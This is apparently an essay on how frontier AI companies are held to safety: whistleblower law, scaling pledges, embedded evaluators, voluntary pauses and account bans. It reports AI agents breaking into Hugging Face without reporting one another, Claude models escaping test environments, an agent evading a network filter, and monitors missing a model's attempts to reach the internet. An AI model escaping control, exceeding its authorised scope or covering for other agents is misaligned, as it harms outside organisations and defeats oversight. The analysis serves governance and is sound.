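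In practice, the 400 who remained would try to take over the work of those who left. Each would have to direct a quarter more work than before, which becomes easier as models need less supervision. A company can also add copies of a model as fast as it can get computing power, while a doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States. Belfield's worry about a growing supply of talent therefore applies more strongly to AI than to graduates.

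Automation may temporarily give a few employees more power, because the researchers who decide what the models work on will be harder to replace than those who used to write the code. But a handful of senior staff, who often own the most shares, are less likely to defy their employer than 3,000 engineers are. Employees who want binding promises from a company would therefore do better to ask while it still needs most of its researchers.

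Automation also removes potential witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR he would have expected the agents in the Hugging Face attack to be willing to report one another. None of them did. If several hundred human engineers had been asked to break into another company, at least one would probably have objected.

### Whether to stay

A cautious employee who resigns may leave the decision to people who worry less. Suppose six of the ten people on a release committee want to delay a model. If three of those six resign, the remaining members will vote four to three to release it. The three who resigned will also not learn about the company's next model, so their warnings will soon be out of date.

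This objection is serious for anyone who has a vote, but most employees don't have one. A researcher whose managers have stopped listening loses little influence by leaving, and may gain some by explaining why in public. Coxon, for example, reached members of Congress within days.

Anthropic's history supports both sides. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because, according to The New Voice of Ukraine, they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety. Their departure created a company that presented itself as the responsible one, but it also took seven people worried about safety out of OpenAI and added a strong competitor to the AI race. Five years later, Coxon left Anthropic with much the same complaint.

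Employees who can still delay a release or improve a test should usually stay. Otherwise, they should usually leave and say publicly why, because a quiet move to a rival gives their old employer little reason to change. Some employees, such as Hubinger and Selsam, have spoken out while keeping their jobs, which lets them object publicly without giving up their influence inside the company. But this requires a tolerant employer, and a junior engineer has less reason than a well-known scientist to expect tolerance.

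### Paying for silence

Companies can also make it expensive for former employees to criticise them. In 2024 Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares that he had already earned unless he signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

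In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

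An engineer who reports that a company cannot reliably control its new AI model may have no broken rule to cite, whereas one who reports a factory for dumping too much waste can point to its permit. The United States has no single whistleblower law that covers everyone. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York an exception, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

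The European Union has instead made more of the dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that neglects such a risk may be breaking the law. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has clearly broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this among its strengths but criticises its high threshold. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be unlikely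 to qualify. (The law also requires companies to report "critical" incidents to the state, and NPR found that OpenAI's incidents fell below that threshold as well.)

The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. Yet the engineer who maintains a server may be the first person to notice a model misusing it. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not cover outside evaluators, who may know more about a model's dangerous abilities than most of the company's staff.

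According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the law protected contractors as well as employees, and an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering outside parties too. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, bargained with the industry in the final weeks before it passed and made or accepted changes that excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and board members (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

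Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the law would help the employees it does cover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, and that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds the remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive lawsuits over what an employee can recover, and a company can afford those more easily than an engineer who has just lost her job.

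Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that the law's whistleblower rules have serious side effects and notes that California already had significant general protections. Any such rule does have a drawback, since an employer may hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who has recently reported a risk. But general protections for people who report crimes don't address the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, which was about dangers that are legal.

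### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report a breach of federal law involving AI or a security weakness that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This would close much of the legal gap, because the danger need not be illegal.

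The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a whistleblower who "reasonably believes" what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording is slightly stricter, since an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, the employer would have to reinstate her with the same seniority and pay twice her lost wages with interest, plus compensation that includes her legal costs. For example, an engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in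 lost wages before interest. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the securities fraud programme with which Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) compares it.

No contract could waive these rights, and no company could require an employee to go to private arbitration before using them. But the bill protects only reports to government bodies, members of Congress and people within the company who can act on them, and does not mention the press or the public. Kokotajlo risked his shares to keep his right to warn the public, and as worded, the bill would not have protected that right. A company could still pay departing staff not to criticise it in the press.

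The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500 listed it as still pending on 5 November. On 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add chip export rules to the defence bill, so its final contents remained open.

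If Congress does not pass the protections by early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. By then Democrats will control both chambers. That need not hurt a bill with equal support from both parties, and 22 groups had endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. States may not fill the gap in the meantime. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill as a whole, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

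### An engineer with a lawful danger to report

Suppose an engineer maintains the computing clusters of a frontier developer in California. Her company plans to let an unreleased model run experiments and change its own training code for several days. No law forbids this. She has seen the monitoring software miss several of the model's attempts to reach the internet, and she thinks the model could copy itself to an outside server.

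The engineer would normally start by objecting to her manager in writing, so that the company can't later deny that it knew. If the manager replies that the test is too important to delay, she could ask colleagues to object with her, but few of them may have clearance to know about the model. She could resign, but the test would go ahead without her. If she wants to report the danger outside the company, her protection depends on which law applies.

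| | SB 53, in force | Federal bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover her? | Probably not, unless her job includes managing safety risks | Yes |
| Must the danger be illegal? | No | No |
| How grave must it be? | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" |
| Who outside the company can receive her report? | The state attorney general or a federal authority | A regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress |

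Under the law as it stood in December 2026, the engineer would take a considerable risk by reporting. Her safest course might be to give her evidence to a colleague who assesses catastrophic risks, because SB 53 would protect that colleague. Even then, the colleague would have to believe that an escaped model could kill dozens of people or do $1 billion in damage, and the engineer has seen only a faulty monitor.

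Her legal position would improve if the company had misled the state. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months. If she learned that the company had left a known danger out of a summary, she could report a possible breach of the law, and California's general whistleblower protections might cover her. But the summaries are confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so she might never see one.

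The federal bill would suit her case much better, but she would still need to be specific. A record of the missed attempts, the date of the planned run and her manager's refusal would probably meet the bill's test, but a general fear that powerful models are dangerous probably would not. The refusal matters because the bill protects reports of a failure to respond, and a company that has just heard of a danger has not yet failed to respond to it.

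She might also be mistaken, since the company may have a second monitor that she doesn't know about. The industry has thousands of employees, so some will misjudge a danger, and one who publishes the details of a weak monitor could help somebody exploit it. It is therefore better to report to an official, who can check the facts in confidence, before going to a newspaper. The chance of being wrong doesn't justify saying nothing, because a mistaken confidential report can be corrected, while an escaped model may be impossible to recall.

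Even the strongest of these protections would preserve only her job and income. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The federal bill gives no agency the power to stop a deployment. An official who agreed with her report could still have no legal means of preventing the test.

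## Company pledges and outside inspection

A company can also restrain itself before any employee has to object. It might promise not to let an unreleased model change its own training code until the company's monitoring software has passed a test. The pledge is unilateral if the company commits to it whatever its rivals do, and conditional if it applies only when rivals verifiably do the same. In a mutual agreement, companies make promises to one another, and each can hold the others to them.

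All these promises need a precise trigger to be credible. A company that promises to pause "if a model becomes too dangerous" can always decide that its latest model isn't. A promise to pause once a model completes half of a published list of hacking tasks is specific enough to check. Someone outside the company must then be able to check whether the model has reached that threshold, and the company must lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

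A unilateral pledge is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on anyone else's conduct, but keeping it can put a company at a disadvantage. In the two-lab race described earlier, a lab that is careful alone does worst of all. A conditional pledge avoids that disadvantage, but two companies that are each waiting for the other to stop can both keep training without breaking their promises.

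A company's condition for acting may go unmet even when its rivals are careful, because the company has to verify that they are. Suppose a company will pause if it can verify that all four of its rivals are careful, and it has an 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each one. If all four are careful, it will still be able to verify this only 41 per cent of the time. Under a mutual agreement, no company has to wait for the others, because they all start together, but they still need a way to inspect one another, and competition law may forbid some of the terms they want.

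### How a safety framework works

Frontier developers make most of their detailed pledges in safety frameworks. An early example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) adopted in September of that year. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", based loosely on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

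The levels worked as if-then rules. Anthropic would test a model for warning signs during training. If the model was about to reach level 3, the company could not train it further until it had security that criminals were unlikely to defeat. It also could not release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

Under one of the triggers, a model reached level 3 if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a list of tasks related to copying itself, including after extra training that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The trigger for weapons was vaguer, because it depended on whether the model "substantially" increased the risk beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed.

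That vagueness became a problem when Anthropic's models came close to some thresholds and, as Anthropic (2026) admitted, no one was sure whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

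Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is the right approach. But the company that gains from a release also writes the tests, runs them and interprets the results. If it reports that a model fell just short of a threshold, outsiders have little way of knowing whether a more thorough test would have shown that the model had crossed it.

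### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic described this as a temporary pause in training. The pledge was unilateral, and Anthropic stated in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

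Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI called this the policy's most significant update yet. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It called this a collective-action problem and added that the situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

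Another reason was practical. Anthropic expected higher levels to require security against the most capable states, and the research institute RAND had judged the strictest standard of that kind "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The new policy separates Anthropic's plans, which apply whatever happens, from its recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix adds conditional pledges about "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

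| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | It will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
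| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
| It is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | It makes no promise to delay |

The last row covers the case where none of Anthropic's three scenarios applies, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The pledge restrains Anthropic when it is far ahead or when everyone else is already careful. If a rival is careless, the pledge does not require Anthropic to wait, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had promised to wait even then.

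Anthropic has since softened the change. In April it added that it might pause even where the conditional pledges did not apply. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Its managers may well do so, but the statement is almost worthless as a pledge, because nobody outside the company could show that they had failed to consider pausing.

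Anthropic also changed its definition of "highly capable." In the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up its research but other factors slowed it equally. This is sensible because the company wants to detect runaway progress, and a steady rate isn't runaway. But it revised the definition in April and again in July, so a rival relying on the February version would have had an outdated one by summer.

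### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some people who had trusted the pledge objected when Anthropic changed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way.

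Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule, which is better than continuing to train in secret. But the change also means that the pledge gave rivals much less assurance than its wording suggested, because a company that can amend a promise when it becomes hard to keep has only promised to do what it would have done anyway. Under the current policy, Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, but Anthropic need not publish a change before the day it takes effect. Giving six months' notice would be little burden in ordinary times and would give employees, customers and other developers a chance to object.

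Anthropic says the original pledge pushed staff to build better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The timing is only partial evidence that the pledge influenced those two companies, because the British government was also asking companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

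Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way such practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible while researchers are scarce, although his evidence is his own recollection. It also works best for practices that companies can copy without giving up much, so a publication rule is easier to spread this way than a pause that lets a competitor take the lead.

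### Scoring companies against their promises

Outsiders can check some pledges from public documents. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

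OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure whether the public can tell that a company kept its promise, not whether it did. For self-policing, though, what the public can tell is often more important, since other developers cannot penalise a breach they can't see.

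The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index measured conduct more broadly. Its reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. Only three of the seven reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The grades depend partly on the reviewers' judgement of what a company ought to do, so a company can keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

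A company faces very few consequences for a low score. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, yet the break-in at Hugging Face still happened a year later, during an internal test that no public document had described beforehand.

### Reports, mutual tests and testing before release

Reading what a company publishes is the least intrusive form of inspection. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It must disclose each redaction in the public version, and at least 200 employees receive the complete text so they can object if the public version misleads. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. About once a year, an outside firm also checks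 whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

Inspectors learn more from testing a model than from reading about it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with tasks such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

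This was a real case of policing between rivals, since each company let a competitor look for faults and publish them. But it was a mild one, because the models were already on sale and both companies knew they would be reporting on each other's products at the same time. An arrangement that depends on goodwill between competitors may also end when they most need it. Around the time of the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over a separate commercial dispute, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

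External testing before release can still change what a company does with a model. Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, get early access and test for particular dangers. They usually see the model only when it is almost finished, and the company sets the terms. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In return, METR had seen unusually sensitive information, including the model's private reasoning, but readers had to trust that the approval process had removed nothing important.

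### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed going much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents would do in a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (That forecast is his own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.)

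He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two would let researchers study systems that actually deceive and cheat, though he did not propose halting training.

His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require government help. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own.

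The order makes sense because a company cannot honour a conditional pledge without knowing what its rivals are doing, and permanent evaluators could tell it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

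Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slower pace, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

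### What access the evaluators received

By mid-October Anthropic had brought in six METR researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It also created two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval.

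OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table sets some of these terms beside Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training |
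| Length | Described as continuing | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Selected models, test results and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | No public results about models used only internally |

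METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broad survey and also wanted to study internal incidents. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they may speak to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first duty in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet standardised such assessments and that it must balance access against security and confidentiality. Those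 are fair reasons to start small, but they do not explain why OpenAI, having already promised employee-like access, was still negotiating with outside auditors over small improvements in what they could see and study, which former OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni says he witnessed.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a useful compromise on employee interviews. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know where the gap is. Similarly, METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether METR agreed with the removal.

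### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

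The Accord has no legal force, though it looks like a mutual agreement because the rivals signed the same document. Trump called it morally binding, but no signatory can sue another for ignoring it, and it sets no fine. The phrase "partner with" also leaves open how much the auditor sees, who pays and whether the results are made public, so a company could comply by hiring an accountant for a week.

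A weak common standard can even make a stronger individual promise easier to forget. When OpenAI announced its November agreements, it presented them as carrying out its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge its chief executive, Altman, had made on 12 September. OpenAI had done well by the Accord's standard but had delivered only part of what Altman promised.

Still, the signatures have some value. A journalist, an investor or an employee can now ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that has no answer will look worse than it would have before. Nvidia also signed the Accord, though only weeks earlier its chief executive had dismissed the most serious fears about AI as invented.

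### The pauses of 2026

Pledges and auditors are meant to make a company stop work when it should. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times without an order from a court or regulator.

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused internal work on its model Astra that does not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
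| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it is pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The August pause on Astra is the best evidence that a safety framework can work. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its framework's "critical" level for cyber attacks, and the company tightened its controls before it was certain. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the company later classified the model at that level. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version on 3 September, two days after announcing the classification. The framework therefore changed how OpenAI handled Astra and delayed its release slightly,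 but did not prevent it.

Most of the other pauses followed accidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's pause came after Claude models escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Press Trust of India traced OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. In each case the company acted after its own safeguards had visibly failed. That is much better than carrying on, but it doesn't show that a company would stop because a test predicted an accident.

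The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release as a result. That must have been expensive for OpenAI, which was then trying to raise at least $30 billion. It is the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier developer accepting a commercial loss because of a test result. But the decision does not cover OpenAI's own use of the model, which can also stray beyond its instructions inside the company.

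No outsider confirmed that any of these pauses took place as described, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A rival with a conditional pledge would have had to take OpenAI's word that it had stopped, and could not have known when OpenAI would resume.

The same companies were less prompt in reporting what had gone wrong. One of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in disclosing it. California's lawsuit alleges more broadly that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it described to state investigators. Companies have every reason to announce a pause quickly, because it makes them look responsible, and less reason to disclose an intrusion into a government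 health system, which makes them look irresponsible. Observers who judge self-restraint by company announcements will therefore tend to learn of the pauses before the incidents, and may never learn of some incidents.

### What an invited inspector can establish

An embedded evaluator could correct that bias, but only for the activity it examines. Suppose a company conducts 200 risky internal runs in a quarter, and in one of them an agent breaks into an outside system. An evaluator who examines 20 runs chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If five runs went wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 41 per cent. If the company chooses the 20 runs, the chance may be zero. Finding a problem is therefore far more informative than finding none, and evaluators need to report how they chose what to examine.

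Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that they cannot read everything, but they don't have to if they can search the records freely and follow up on whatever looks odd. The breadth of METR's access at Anthropic therefore matters more than the size of its team. OpenAI's assessors have less of this freedom because they agree on the scope of each assessment beforehand.

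Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but the evaluators have less power. A bank supervisor has legal authority to demand records, and the bank cannot end an inspection whose findings it dislikes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR's only sanction would be to embarrass the company by publicising the withdrawal.

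Financial ties between evaluators and laboratories create a further difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under Anthropic's own policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it and similar companies for all their revenue. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it helps sell Anthropic's products and so has a reason not to frighten customers.

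Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this conflict, and Anthropic has discussed pilots funded this way, but there may not be enough such nonprofits. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". An industry fund that every frontier developer paid into and none controlled would weaken the link between a company and its inspector, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

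Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, even when they work inside the company's offices. Before it signed its November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the published evidence does not settle it. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

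These limits matter most for models that a company uses only internally, because no customer or independent researcher can catch what the inspector misses. Apollo is to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developer during internal use, which is one of the most valuable checks any of the assessors will make. Transluce is allowed to test unreleased models but cannot publish its findings about those that stay inside the company.

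Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of any internal model whose risks from misbehaviour or automated research significantly exceed those it has already described. It has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model qualifies. The attack on Hugging Face peaked and ended within three days, so a report on that timetable would have reached other developers several weeks after they needed to know about the danger.

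## Banning malicious users and warning other developers

When a model runs on a developer's servers, the developer can see what people ask it for and close the accounts of those who use it to steal or spy. Inspections of AI companies don't reach many of these people, because they don't work for an AI company and have made no pledge.

### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Detection usually starts with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, such as those resembling an attempt to break into a server. Staff then examine the account that sent the request and look for others that seem to belong to the same people. They decide whether the user is a thief or a security consultant testing a client's network with permission. If they conclude he is a thief, they close his accounts and adjust the classifiers to catch similar behaviour. They may also tell his victims, other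 companies and the police.

An AI company sometimes first learns of malicious users from another company. In 2026 OpenAI shut down a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that started the investigation. OpenAI later passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

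Closing an account right away stops the harm, but the developer can no longer see what the user is doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a covert propaganda operation who asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. Investigators would have missed this if they had closed the accounts after the first suspicious post. Waiting to close an account is harder to justify when the user is stealing from someone.

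The developer also needs to keep the account's records after closing it. Under American law, a government agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, though Anthropic notes that the request alone does not require the company to disclose anything. The police can only make the request if they know the account exists, so the developer often has to contact them first.

### What a warning is worth

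Suppose a fraudster can use five providers, and each takes two months on average to detect him. If he moves to the next provider after each ban and the providers don't warn each other, he gets about ten months of use. If the first provider warns the other four and they recognise him when he arrives, he gets about two months.

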